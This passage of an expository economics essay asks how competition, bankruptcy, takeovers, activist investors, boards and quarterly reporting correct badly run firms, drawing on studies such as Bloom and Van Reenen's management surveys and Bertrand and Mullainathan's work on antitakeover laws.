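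Selection seems to work much faster on young and small firms. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen used an American census survey of plants with similar questions about management. Older plants scored higher on average and their scores varied less, with the sharpest contrast between plants up to five years old and the rest. They attribute this to badly managed plants closing soon after they open, though managers at some young plants must also have learned to run them better.

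British official data also support this. The Office for National Statistics surveyed management practices in 2016, 2019, 2020 and 2023. According to the Economics Observatory's *Do managers matter?*, scores improved between 2016 and 2023 chiefly because poorly managed small firms disappeared. That is quick compared with the calculation above, but the pandemic fell within this period, and many small firms may have closed for reasons unrelated to their management. Many badly managed firms remained in 2023.

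A badly run start-up may well be gone before the next election, while an established manufacturer with the same faults is likely to last for decades. The executives whose errors could do the most damage mostly run established companies.

Studies that measure productivity instead of management may understate how well selection works. Statistics offices usually record a plant's revenue, not how many units it made. Suppose two bakeries use the same inputs. One bakes 1,200 loaves and sells them for $2 each, while the other bakes 1,000 and sells them for $2.40 each. Both take in $2,400, so they look equally productive, even though the first makes 20% more bread.

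Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could see each plant's prices and quantities separately. More efficient plants tended to charge less, which hid part of their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand both affected a plant's survival more than earlier studies had suggested. The efficiency result supports trust in competition, but the demand result means that a wasteful plant can survive if customers like its product or have no other supplier nearby.

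### Why badly run textile plants survived in India

Firms may have scored low because better management costs more than it brings in, or because it doesn't suit them, in which case competition would have nothing to correct. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) with a randomised experiment at 17 large textile firms near Mumbai.

Consultants first spent a month at every plant in the experiment, diagnosing its weaknesses and recommending improvements. They then spent four more months at a randomly chosen treatment group of plants, helping to put the recommendations into practice. The control plants got only the diagnosis. Any later difference between the two groups should therefore be due to the extra help or to chance.

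The treatment plants' productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and their owners opened more plants within three years. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps records of such trials, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth and output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000 per firm.

The firms got the consulting free. It cost the researchers $75,000 for each treatment plant and $20,000 for each control plant, at half the consultants' usual price. A firm paying the full commercial rate would have spent about $250,000 and earned it back in a little over nine months. The sample was only seventeen large firms, and the result does not hold for businesses of every size. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues report in *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector* that trials of training for very small businesses have had mixed results, including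 a few negative ones.

The owners do not seem to have known they were making a mistake. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, offers a tentative explanation. Many firms knew that others recorded defects, machine breakdowns and stock levels, but did not believe that doing so would raise profits. They had often never heard of less common practices, such as daily factory meetings and written operating procedures. Information alone was not enough, since the control firms typically failed to adopt the more complex practices even after the consultants recommended them.

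Alchian expected managers to copy firms that seemed to be doing well. To do that, they have to see what those firms do differently and believe that it matters. A manager visiting a rival can see a new loom, but probably not how the rival decides which loom to repair first.

Selection should have worked even if imitation did not, because a better-run rival could have undercut these plants. Bloom (2011), in a policy brief also called *Does Management Matter?*, explains why none had. India charged a 50% tariff on Chinese imports and restricted foreign ownership, which kept out the competitors most likely to be better managed. Well-run Indian firms struggled to expand because the courts were so overloaded that an owner had little hope of successfully prosecuting a manager for fraud. Owners therefore left important decisions to relatives, and a firm could grow only as far as the family could supervise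 it. These firms could have found the money to reinvest, which is what makes good firms grow in the theory of selection, but they could not find enough managers they trusted.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. They were still well ahead of the control plants. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. In nine years, roughly two terms of a typical parliament, imitation and competition had done little to spread these methods between firms, even though the methods paid for themselves within a year.

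India's tariffs and courts make this an extreme case. A well-run rival would expand more easily in a country with open trade and working courts, and comparisons between countries support this. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen found that a firm whose management score is one standard deviation higher has about 268 more employees in the United States, but only about 68 more in southern Europe. Higher tariffs and stricter employment regulation also weakened the link between good management and size.

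### Competition and inherited control

In the 2007 study, the worst-run firms were concentrated among those with few or no competitors and those whose largest shareholder was a family that had passed the job of chief executive to the eldest son. The table gives the percentage of firms that scored two or less.

| | Few competitors, or control passed to eldest son | Many competitors, and no such succession |
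|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| France, Germany and Britain | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| All four countries | 9.7% | 2.9% |

Weak competition and choosing leaders by birth order seem to account for more than half of the long tail of badly run firms, and competition accounts for about two-thirds of that. The top row suggests that very bad management is rare among firms that face strong competition and do not choose their leaders by birth order. Even so, one in 19 European firms in that group scored two or less, so having many competitors is not enough to keep badly run firms out.

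Firms run by the eldest son scored about 0.6 points lower on the 1 to 5 management scale than other firms of similar size. They made up about 15% of the French and British firms but only 3% of the American and German ones. Family ownership did no harm by itself, and family-owned firms with an outside chief executive were managed slightly better than average. Eldest-son firms do worse because the family chooses from very few candidates, often at birth, and perhaps because heirs see little reason to prepare for a job they will get anyway.

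Inherited control also makes a firm harder to correct. A family may enjoy running the business that bears its name and accept a lower return in exchange. Alchian's test for survival requires only a positive profit, so a family that doesn't mind a low one can keep the firm going for generations.

Competition could improve the average firm by driving out badly run firms or by frightening managers into doing better. Bloom and Van Reenen could not separate these two effects. Managers in competitive industries did not work significantly longer hours, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, although they may have worked harder in the same hours. Management scores varied somewhat less in competitive industries, as they would if the worst firms had closed, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

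The effect is modest in the larger surveys, which give a better idea of its size. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen measured competition in several ways. When they measured it by how thin profit margins were in each industry, a one-standard-deviation increase in competition went with an increase in management scores of 0.06 standard deviations. The figure rose to 0.11 when they gave large firms more weight. This suggests that competition also helps well-run firms become large, though the difference between the two figures is not statistically conclusive.

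### Competition between public hospitals

All these comparisons share a weakness, because management may affect competition as well as the reverse. A very well-run firm can drive away its rivals, and a survey would then find excellent management in an industry with little competition. A good test needs differences in competition that are unrelated to how well firms are managed.

*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper, Seiler and colleagues, 2015) found that competition improved management in England's public hospitals. Central government decides which of these hospitals to close. Closures are unpopular, so governments avoid them in areas where they expect a close election. Politically marginal areas therefore keep more hospitals than safe ones, for reasons unrelated to how well the hospitals are run. Using these extra hospitals to estimate the effect of competition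 on their neighbours, Bloom and colleagues found that one additional rival raised a hospital's management quality by 0.4 standard deviations and increased survival after heart attacks by 9.7%.

This is the strongest evidence that competition itself improves management, and it shows that competition benefited patients as well as raising managers' scores. The main doubt is whether governments also favour marginal areas in other ways that help hospitals. If they do, the estimate overstates the benefit of competition. The estimate also measures the effect of adding one neighbouring hospital in a sector where most hospitals have only a few, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of a twentieth competitor in a crowded industry.

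This result complicates the comparison between firms and governments, because the hospitals were state-owned and did not face liquidation as private companies do. Their managers improved because patients could go to other hospitals, and those alternatives existed partly because politicians feared voters. Governments can evidently use competition within their own services, at least where people have a choice of provider.

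Government-owned organisations scored lower on management in every sector that Bloom, Genakos and colleagues studied. They were especially weak at managing staff. They were more likely to promote people for length of service and much less likely to retrain or move those who persistently did poor work. Unions and limits on managers' freedom may explain some of this, so the gap doesn't prove that public ownership itself causes worse management, but it is roughly what people who believe that markets correct bad management would expect.

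### A weaker response in the United States

The American economy may now correct firms more slowly than it used to. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues (2020) considered two possible causes of a long decline in the rate at which jobs move from shrinking businesses to growing ones. Businesses might have become more alike, leaving less reason for jobs to move, or they might differ as much as ever but respond less to the differences.

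Changes in productivity had become more uneven across businesses, which should have moved more jobs between them. But a business with a given productivity advantage added fewer jobs than it would have in earlier decades, and one with a given disadvantage cut fewer. There is suggestive evidence that this held back productivity in the economy as a whole.

Under the market-share formula, halving the gap in growth rates between good and bad firms would double the time selection takes. The cause of the change matters to anyone hoping to reverse it. Hiring and firing may have become more expensive, or strong firms may prefer to keep prices high instead of expanding, but the measured response is the same in either case.

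### What bankruptcy corrects

Bankruptcy is much more abrupt than a gradual loss of market share, but it corrects only one kind of failure, the inability to pay debts. A badly run firm with little debt or a large cash reserve may never face bankruptcy, while a well-run firm that borrowed heavily just before a recession might. Creditors have no reason to act on harm to outsiders unless it threatens their repayment. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars in American penalties for its diesel software and remained solvent.

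What happens to a bankrupt firm depends on the procedure. Liquidation, under Chapter 7 of the American bankruptcy code, ends the firm. A trustee sells the firm's assets and divides the proceeds among the creditors in an order set by law. The managers lose their jobs and their strategy ends, but the buildings, machines and brands may go to someone who uses them better.

Reorganisation under Chapter 11 lets a firm keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The existing managers normally stay in charge. A court can replace them with a trustee if it finds fraud, incompetence or gross mismanagement, but ordinary bad judgement is not usually enough. For the first 120 days, only the firm can propose a plan for repaying its creditors, and the court can extend this period to as long as 18 months. The creditors then vote in separate classes. A class accepts the plan if its supporters make up more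 than half of the creditors who vote and hold at least two-thirds of the debt owed to those voters. The court must also be satisfied that the firm is unlikely to need liquidation or another reorganisation soon afterwards.

In administration, an insolvency procedure under English law, a licensed insolvency practitioner takes control from the directors. This makes it more likely that someone will reconsider the strategy, but it may also lead directors to put off asking for help.

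Chapter 11 is useful when a firm has a sound business but too much debt, because selling it off in pieces would destroy value for everyone. But a plan that reduces the debt can leave the original mistakes in place. In *Postbankruptcy Performance and Management Turnover* (1995), Edith Hotchkiss followed 197 public companies that had come out of Chapter 11. Over 40% continued to make operating losses during the next three years, and 32% went bankrupt again or had to renegotiate their debts privately. Companies did worse when the old managers had stayed involved in the restructuring.

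Those managers may have caused the poor results, or they may have stayed mostly at firms whose problems nobody else wanted to take on. Either way, reorganised companies often needed correcting again within a few years.

### Zombie firms

Some failing firms, called zombie firms, avoid bankruptcy for years even though their profits do not cover their interest payments. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, use a common definition that counts firms that are at least ten years old and have failed to cover their interest for three years in a row. The age limit leaves out start-ups, which often lose money while they develop a product.

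Lenders are often the reason these firms survive. A bank that forces a borrower into bankruptcy has to record a loss, while a bank that extends the loan can go on treating it as good, and the borrower may yet recover. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes how Japanese banks did this on a large scale after property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. The "zombie" firms they kept alive held on to workers and customers and kept prices low, so healthy firms in the same industries invested less and hired fewer people. Competition was then working partly in reverse, because the survival of weaker firms was holding back stronger ones.

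Zombie companies rose from about 4% of listed companies in 14 rich countries in the 1980s to about 15% in 2017, according to *Corporate Zombies* (2022) by Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements. They counted a company as a zombie if it could not cover its interest from profits and had a low market value for its industry. The second condition excludes companies that investors expect to do well later. Most zombies were smaller companies, so their share of total assets was considerably lower. The count stops before the pandemic, when governments supported many struggling firms, and before the later rise in interest rates.

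Lenders are sometimes right to wait. About 60% of the zombie companies in Banerjee and Hofmann's data eventually recovered, and only about 25% left the market. But the recovered companies still did worse than those that had never been zombies, and many became zombies again.

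## How boards and takeovers replace managers

An outsider can buy a badly run company and replace its managers. Unlike bankruptcy, such a takeover can happen while the company is still making money. The takeover threat matters most for large, established firms, which may be able to waste money for decades without failing.

### Manne's market for control

In his 1965 article *Mergers and the market for corporate control*, the American legal scholar Henry Manne argued that control of a company is a valuable asset in its own right. A buyer may want a company in order to run it better, not to gain economies of scale or monopoly profits. When managers run a company badly, it earns less than it could and its share price falls. Small shareholders can't discipline the managers themselves, but they can sell their shares to an outsider who buys enough to elect a new board, replaces the managers and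 profits when the price recovers. Worse management lowers the share price further, which increases the outsider's potential profit.

The blog post *Maximum Maximization* gives the example of a monopoly that earns $50 million a year, which investors value at $1 billion when the interest rate is 5%. Better managers could earn $100 million a year, which would make the company worth $2 billion. A raider buys 50.1% of the shares for $501 million and replaces the chief executive, and the stake is soon worth about $1 billion. Without the raider, the company could keep earning half of what it could indefinitely, because it has no competitors and easily passes Alchian's test of positive profit.

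Manne's argument depends on share prices closely tracking the quality of management. He knew that many people trade shares without reliable information, but replied in a footnote that "intelligence rather than ignorance ultimately determines the course of individual share prices" (quoted in Lehn (1999), *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*). This may be true over several years, but it helps little when managers have hidden an error from investors.

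The threat of a takeover can also distort a company's share price. Suppose a badly run company's shares are worth $10 under its present managers, and investors see an even chance of a bid at $16. They will pay about $13, so the company looks better run than it is and a raider has to pay more. According to the online magazine Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Alex Edmans warns that the higher price can mislead directors who judge their managers by it.

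There is decent evidence that hostile bidders, who buy a company against its managers' wishes, pick badly run companies. Lehn notes that their targets have usually had low market values relative to their assets and have often spent spare cash on projects that lost money. He and Mark Mitchell studied acquisitions from the 1980s in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?* (1990). They found that companies that later became takeover targets had made acquisitions that lowered their own share prices, on average, while acquisitions by companies that stayed independent had raised theirs. The worse investors reacted to an acquisition, the more likely the acquirer was to become a target. This may partly reflect bidders' preference for cheap shares, but it is what Manne's theory predicts, and bad acquisitions are a strategic error that management scores don't measure.

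### Why shareholders hold out

The raider in the monopoly example buys half the company at its old price, but shareholders who understood the plan would refuse to sell for that little. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) showed that such refusals can protect bad managers even when every shareholder would benefit from replacing them.

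Suppose the monopoly has 100 million shares, worth $10 each now and $20 under better managers. The raider spends $50 million on research, lawyers and bankers, and offers $14 a share. Someone with 1,000 shares can sell them for $14,000, but they will be worth $20,000 if the bid succeeds without them. No small shareholder's decision affects the result, so anyone who expects the bid to succeed keeps their shares. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells and the bid fails. The raider can persuade people to sell by offering $20, but then makes nothing on the shares and loses the $50 million.

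*The Foundations of Freezeout Laws in Takeovers* (Amihud, Kahan and Sundaram, 2003) points out, however, that a shareholder who is certain the bid will fail should accept $14 for shares that will otherwise be worth $10. So the argument proves only that a bid below the improved value can't be certain to succeed, not that it must fail.

A raider can also make money on shares bought quietly before the bid. If the raider in the example already owns 5% of the company, those five million shares gain $10 each, or $50 million. That just covers the costs of the bid, even if the raider pays the full $20 for all the other shares. But the gain is this large only because the company's managers have wasted half its potential value. If better managers could raise its value by only 20%, the stake would gain $10 million, far less than the bid costs. American law makes it hard to build a much larger stake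 in secret, because investors have to disclose holdings above 5% within days.

American takeover law offers a better solution, the freezeout, which lets a raider force the remaining shareholders to sell after a successful bid. Amihud and colleagues analyse a rule that pays these shareholders the higher of the offer price and the share price just before the offer. At $14 a share, holding out then brings no extra money. In their model, bids under this rule succeed whenever the improvement is worth more than the cost of the bid, and they argue that American practice is close to the rule.

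The free-rider problem is probably not the main reason bad managers survive in the United States today. Even with a freezeout, a takeover corrects only large errors. Raiders usually have to pay well above the market price, partly because other bidders may appear. If a raider has to pay 30% extra, a takeover is unlikely to threaten managers who waste a tenth of the company's value.

### Pills and founders' votes

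Managers can also defend themselves against takeovers. The strongest defence is the poison pill, which makes a large stake ruinously expensive for a bidder. If an outsider buys more than a certain percentage of the shares, usually 10% to 15%, every other shareholder can buy two new shares for the price of one (Cato Institute, 2007).

Suppose a raider buys 15 million of the monopoly's 100 million shares at $10 each and triggers the pill. The holders of the other 85 million shares then buy two new shares for each one they own, at $10 per pair. The company receives $850 million and issues 170 million shares. It is now worth $1.85 billion, divided among 270 million shares, or about $6.85 each. The raider's stake falls from 15% to less than 6% and loses about $47 million in value. Raiders therefore almost never trigger a pill.

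A board can cancel its own pill, so a raider can try to elect new directors who will cancel it. Many companies slow this down with a staggered board, on which only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, so the raider has to win at two annual meetings. Managers protected by both a pill and a staggered board can resist almost any bid. British managers have much less protection, because they can't act to frustrate a bid without shareholders' consent.

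Directors are sometimes right to resist a bid. In 2011 a Delaware court allowed Airgas, an American gas supplier, to keep its poison pill in place against a $70-a-share offer from Air Products, which then dropped its bid. In 2015 Airgas agreed to sell itself to another company for $143 a share. Its directors had argued that $70 was too low, and they seem to have been right, although the whole stock market had also risen a lot by then.

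Unequal voting shares protect managers even better than pills do. Grossman and Hart (1987), in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, treat securities as bundles of voting rights and claims on income, which a company can divide up in different ways. A founder who owns a tenth of the shares, each with ten votes, has about 53% of the votes if the other shares have one vote each. Other investors can sell their shares and lower the price, but they can't replace the founder. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way, with a majority of the votes but well under a fifth of the shares.

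Hostile bids peaked at about 40% of American takeovers in 1967 and had fallen to about 5% by 2013. The takeover threat may have weakened less than these figures suggest, because managers who fear a bid may run the company better or agree to a friendly sale. But many managers at large companies now have good reason to think nobody can buy the company without their agreement.

### What happened when states protected managers

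If the takeover threat disciplines managers, they should behave differently when it weakens. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested this with laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made a raider whose stake passed a set size wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Many raiders in the 1980s borrowed heavily and relied on selling parts of the company to repay the debt, so the delay often made a bid impossible to finance.

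Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. Delaware passed its law in 1988, while California never passed one. Both plants faced the same local economy, so any difference in how they changed after 1988 could be an effect of the law. The study made such comparisons across thousands of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

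Wages at protected companies' plants rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. Managers closed or sold fewer old plants but opened or bought fewer new ones, so the companies stayed about the same size. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Most of these managers seem to have wanted a quiet life and avoided difficult decisions, perhaps paying higher wages to keep the peace with their staff. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that most did not use their freedom to build empires.

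If this is right, the takeover threat mainly pushes managers to correct errors they already know about, such as keeping an old plant open years too long, and may do less about errors they don't recognise.

Later researchers have raised serious doubts about using these laws as a test. *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) argues that a law's effect depends on the state's other takeover laws, the defences a company already had and recent court rulings. The laws were also not an outside event for the companies that lobbied for them. Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves mention that people called Arizona's law the "Greyhound Bill" because the bus company's executives had practically written it.

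Baker (2025) reports in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* that legal scholars consider state antitakeover laws largely redundant, because Delaware's courts had approved the poison pill in 1985. A board can adopt a pill almost as soon as a raider appears, so even a company without one has what lawyers call a shadow pill.

Baker also objects to the statistics. States passed their laws in different years, and the usual method compares newly protected companies with all the others, including those already protected. Suppose protection lowers productivity by 1% every year, and one state passes its law in 1985 and another in 1988. In 1989, productivity falls by 1% in both states, so comparing them shows no effect from the second law. The same problem can also make a law appear to have an effect when it has none. When Baker used methods designed to avoid this problem, he found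 little evidence that the laws consistently changed anything. He kept this conclusion in a revised version, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*.

The quiet-life result therefore deserves less confidence than its fame suggests. But Baker's finding doesn't show that the takeover threat is useless. If the poison pill had already blocked most hostile bids, these laws barely changed the threat, so studying them can't tell us what happens when the threat disappears.

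### Moving plants to better owners

Most takeovers are friendly, and these can also correct bad management if well-run companies buy from badly run ones. Sadun, Schuh and colleagues (2025), in *Management and Firm Dynamism*, studied this with census surveys of about 60,000 American plants. Well-managed companies bought and opened more plants than others. They also sold and closed a larger share of their plants, but on balance they expanded.

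Plants improved under better-managed owners. Sadun and colleagues looked at plants that changed hands between 2010 and 2015 and compared the new owner's management score with the old owner's. By 2015 the average plant's score had risen by about 31% of the difference. Revenue per worker also grew faster at plants whose new owners were better managed. In their international data, well-run owners cut investment fairly soon after buying, but it was a few years before the workforce shrank or revenue clearly rose. Even a successful takeover is therefore a slow way to correct a badly run factory, though far quicker than waiting for competitors to take its market share.

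Sadun and colleagues also estimate that banning mergers and acquisitions would reduce GDP by about 15%. They fitted a model to data on plants, then simulated the economy with and without a market for plants. In the July 2025 version, average output is 4.15 units with mergers and 3.62 without. These figures imply that a ban would lower output by about 13%, while 15% is the gain from allowing mergers.

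The model probably overstates the benefit, because it ignores that merged companies can gain power over prices. Equitable Growth's *New research on market power and productivity* describes a study of American factories by Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce, which found higher mark-ups (the gap between prices and costs) after mergers but no significant gain in productivity. The studies may disagree partly because Sadun and colleagues focus on who the buyer is. A merger can help when the buyer is much better managed than the seller, even if the average merger doesn't.

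A larger problem with relying on mergers to remove bad leaders is that the owner usually has to agree to sell. A chief executive who sells a neglected factory to a better company has corrected an error at the factory but still runs the rest of the business.

### Activist investors

Activist investors now do much of what hostile bidders did in the 1980s. An activist, usually a hedge fund, buys a few percent of a company's shares and demands changes, such as a new strategy, a sale of the company or a new chief executive. If the board refuses, the activist can ask shareholders to elect different directors. A poison pill limits how many shares the activist can buy, but it doesn't stop other shareholders from voting with the activist.

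In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the shares, because several large investment funds supported it. Boards often give in to activist investors without a shareholder vote. Starbucks replaced its chief executive in August 2024, when its sales were falling and the activist fund Elliott had bought a large stake, although the board might have acted without Elliott. He had been in the job for 17 months, which is much shorter than the time between most elections.

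Activists also face a free-rider problem, since they pay for the whole campaign but get only their share of the benefit. *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (Nickolay Gantchev, 2013) estimated that a campaign ending in a contested vote costs $10.7 million on average. An activist with 6% of a $1 billion company gains $60 million if the company's value doubles, but only $6 million if it rises by a tenth. So activists, like raiders, have little reason to pursue small errors at small companies.

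Alon Brav and colleagues studied hedge fund campaigns at American companies from 2001 to 2006 in *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008). The activists achieved at least some of their aims in about two-thirds of cases, and share prices rose by about 7% around the time a campaign became public. Chief executives also left more often afterwards. Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor (2009) found that the gains came mostly from companies that another firm then bought. Much of the benefit of activism may therefore come from takeovers in which the activist finds the buyer.

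Activists can clearly get managers replaced, but it is much less clear that large companies do better in the long term as a result. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2019) found that the average long-term gain came from the smallest fifth of targets, companies worth about $22 million on average. The other four-fifths showed no significant gain.

### How often boards dismiss chief executives

Raiders and activists work through the board of directors, which can also dismiss a chief executive on its own. Boards rarely do so openly. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) puts the rate at large American companies at about 2% a year. If that rate were constant, the average wait for a dismissal would be 50 years, and about 90% of chief executives would go five years without being dismissed.

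Newer estimates of the dismissal rate are somewhat higher. Strategy&, a consulting business owned by PwC, found that 17.5% of the world's 2,500 largest listed companies changed chief executive in 2018, and that about a fifth of those departures were forced. At that rate, about 3.5% of companies dismiss their chief executive each year, and a company goes an average of about 29 years between dismissals. It was also the first year in the study in which boards dismissed more chief executives for ethical lapses than for poor financial results.

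A patient board may be right to wait, because one bad year is weak evidence of a bad chief executive. Suppose half of chief executives are good and half are bad, and that good ones have a bad year 40% of the time and bad ones do 60% of the time. After one bad year, the chance that the chief executive is bad is 60%. After three bad years in a row it is about 77%, so a board that dismissed every chief executive at that point would be dismissing a good one almost a quarter of the time.

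Taylor modeled a board that learns from profits in roughly this way and found that caution alone could not explain how rarely boards dismiss chief executives. To match the actual rate, the average board had to act as if replacing a chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of this figure to directors' own reluctance rather than to real costs for the company. In his model, shareholder value would rise by about 3% if this reluctance disappeared.

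In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen think that boards remove more chief executives for poor performance than the official figures suggest. Companies often describe a dismissal as a retirement, so Jenter and Lewellen estimated how many departures of either kind would not have happened if the company had done well. If, for example, 6% of successful chief executives leave each year but 10% of all chief executives do, then poor performance explains about four in every ten departures. They estimate the actual share at 38% to 55%.

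If 10% of chief executives leave each year, Jenter and Lewellen's estimate implies that poor performance removes 3.8% to 5.5% of all chief executives each year, an average wait of 18 to 26 years. That average includes those who perform well, so the wait is shorter for those who perform badly. The estimate is probably a better measure of how boards respond to poor results than the number of announced dismissals. But Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem to learn slowly about a chief executive's ability.

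### Dismissal for bad luck

Boards also dismiss chief executives for things they did not cause. A sensible board would compare its company with others in the same industry. If the oil price collapses and every oil company loses money, the losses are little evidence of how well any one chief executive performed. Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, tested whether boards make this comparison, using 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009.

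"CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation" found that boards only partly adjust for industry and market conditions when they judge chief executives. When an industry's performance fell from the best tenth to the worst tenth, its chief executives became twice as likely to lose their jobs. A fall in the stock market had a similar but smaller effect. Voters make comparable mistakes about luck, but directors have less excuse because they meet the chief executive regularly and can easily look up how competitors are doing.

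A more charitable explanation is that a downturn may expose weaknesses that easy profits had hidden, or may call for different skills, such as cutting costs instead of expanding. A board could then have good reasons to replace a manager who had done nothing wrong. But this can't easily explain why boards tolerate the same weaknesses in good years, when a replacement would have more time to prepare.

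Some managers who deserve to be replaced also keep their jobs through luck. A manager who makes a serious mistake in a booming industry may stay for years because the company's results still look good.

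## What quarterly reporting speeds up and what it distorts

Boards, raiders and activist investors judge managers largely by the results a company publishes. A listed American company has to publish its results every three months, but someone still has to act on that information to remove a manager.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, requires most listed companies to file a Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters of their financial year and an annual report after the fourth. According to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal to relax this duty, larger companies have 40 days after the quarter ends to file, and the rest have 45. In each 10-Q, a company must publish financial statements, explain its results, and disclose legal proceedings and any material change in its risks, though smaller companies can leave out the risk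 update. The chief executive and the finance chief certify each report.

An outside accountant reviews the quarterly statements but does not audit them. The accountant reports whether anything seems to need correcting, without giving an opinion on whether the accounts are fair.

### How a bad quarter reaches the board

Suppose a retailer switches to cheaper suppliers in January and loses customers as a result. Its accountants close the books at the end of March and find that profit has fallen. The company announces the main figures in a press release, and analysts compare them with their forecasts. If profit is lower than expected, analysts cut their forecasts for later quarters, investors sell, and the share price falls. The full report is due by 10 May.

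Lenders may react too. Many loan agreements limit a company's debt to some multiple of its annual earnings. If the retailer owes $400 million and the limit is four times earnings, a fall in earnings from $120 million to $95 million raises the ratio from 3.3 to 4.2. The lenders can then demand repayment, though they often settle for a fee and some changes to the business.

By now the directors face a lower share price and worried lenders. They can order the managers to go back to the old suppliers, replace the managers, or wait another quarter. Boards seldom dismiss a chief executive, so they will probably wait, especially if the managers blame the weather. The report has helped outsiders notice a problem, but they can't tell what caused it from a fall in profit.

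The SEC cites some evidence that frequent reports help investors notice what is happening inside a firm. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2018) found signs that shareholders who receive reports more often are better at stopping managers from misusing company resources. Robert Stoumbos (2023) found that the gap between well-informed investors and the rest grows steadily after each earnings announcement, until the next one narrows it.

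### How long a bad strategy stays hidden

Frequent reports don't guarantee early detection, because profits also vary for reasons unrelated to strategy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bad strategy costs a company *L* points of profit margin, and that its quarterly margin varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. After *n* independent quarters, the average margin has a standard error of 3/√*n*. A common rule of thumb treats a loss as probably real once it is two standard errors from zero, which happens when

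*n* = (2 × 3/*L*)².

A loss of 1 point therefore takes 36 quarters, or nine years, to show, which is longer than two American presidential terms, while a loss of 6 points shows in a single quarter.

The table compares the wait under quarterly and half-yearly reporting when a loss begins at the start of a half-year. It leaves out the weeks the company takes to file.

| Loss of margin | Wait with quarterly reports | Wait with half-yearly reports |
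|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9 years | 9 years |
| 2 points | 2 years 3 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 3 points | 1 year | 1 year |
| 6 points | 3 months | 6 months |

Reporting quarterly instead of half-yearly hardly helps investors detect the small losses. Half-yearly reports give them half as many figures, but each one is more reliable because it averages two quarters, which lowers the margin's standard deviation to about 2.1 points.

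Frequency matters much more for a large, sudden loss. If the 6-point loss begins halfway through a half-year, the half-yearly margin falls by only 3 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, and investors could easily dismiss it as chance. They would have to wait for the next half-yearly figure, nine months after the loss began, whereas a quarterly figure would have shown it after three months.

These waits are somewhat optimistic because they assume that investors know what the margin would have been under a good strategy. Also, even after 36 quarters, about half of the companies with a 1-point loss would still fall short of the two-standard-error mark. But investors can compare a company with its rivals. If this removes industry-wide swings and cuts the standard deviation to 1.5 points, the wait for a 1-point loss drops from 36 quarters to nine.

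Investors could also act on weaker evidence, but they would then punish more managers who had done nothing wrong. If the swings follow a normal distribution, a soundly run company has about a 2.3% chance of a quarter with a margin at least two standard deviations below its usual level. Over nine years, the chance of at least one such quarter is about 56%. A board that changed course after every such quarter would eventually abandon a good strategy.

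### Cutting investment to protect the quarter

Managers know that outsiders read quarterly figures this way, so they may run the company to improve the figures. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, published in 2005 by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, surveyed 400 executives. According to the SEC, 78% said they would give up at least a small amount of long-term value to make earnings smoother. The survey shows that executives feel this pressure strongly, but it doesn't measure how much value companies lose. A small sacrifice might be trivial, and executives may not do what they say they would.

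*Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) tested whether more frequent reports change what companies do. The worry is that they discourage long-term investment. Suppose a factory upgrade costs $5 million in each of the first two quarters and brings in $8 million in each of the next two. An annual report would show a gain of $6 million, but quarterly reports would show two losses first. If investors can't tell a good long-term project from waste, the share price may fall, and a manager whose pay or job depends on the price may never start the upgrade.

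This can happen even when investors expect it. In a model that the economist Jeremy Stein published in 1989, investors know that managers are tempted to underinvest, and they price the shares accordingly. But if investors trusted managers to invest properly, a manager could cut spending and pass off the extra profit as good performance. Kraft and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, because managers and investors would both be better off if managers didn't underinvest, yet each manager has a reason to do so.

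They tested this on American companies between 1950 and 1970. The SEC began to require half-yearly reports in 1955 and quarterly ones in 1970. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already reporting quarterly by the mid-1950s because the exchange had pressed them to. The smaller American Stock Exchange did not push for it until 1962. Some companies therefore had to start reporting more often while similar companies did not have to change.

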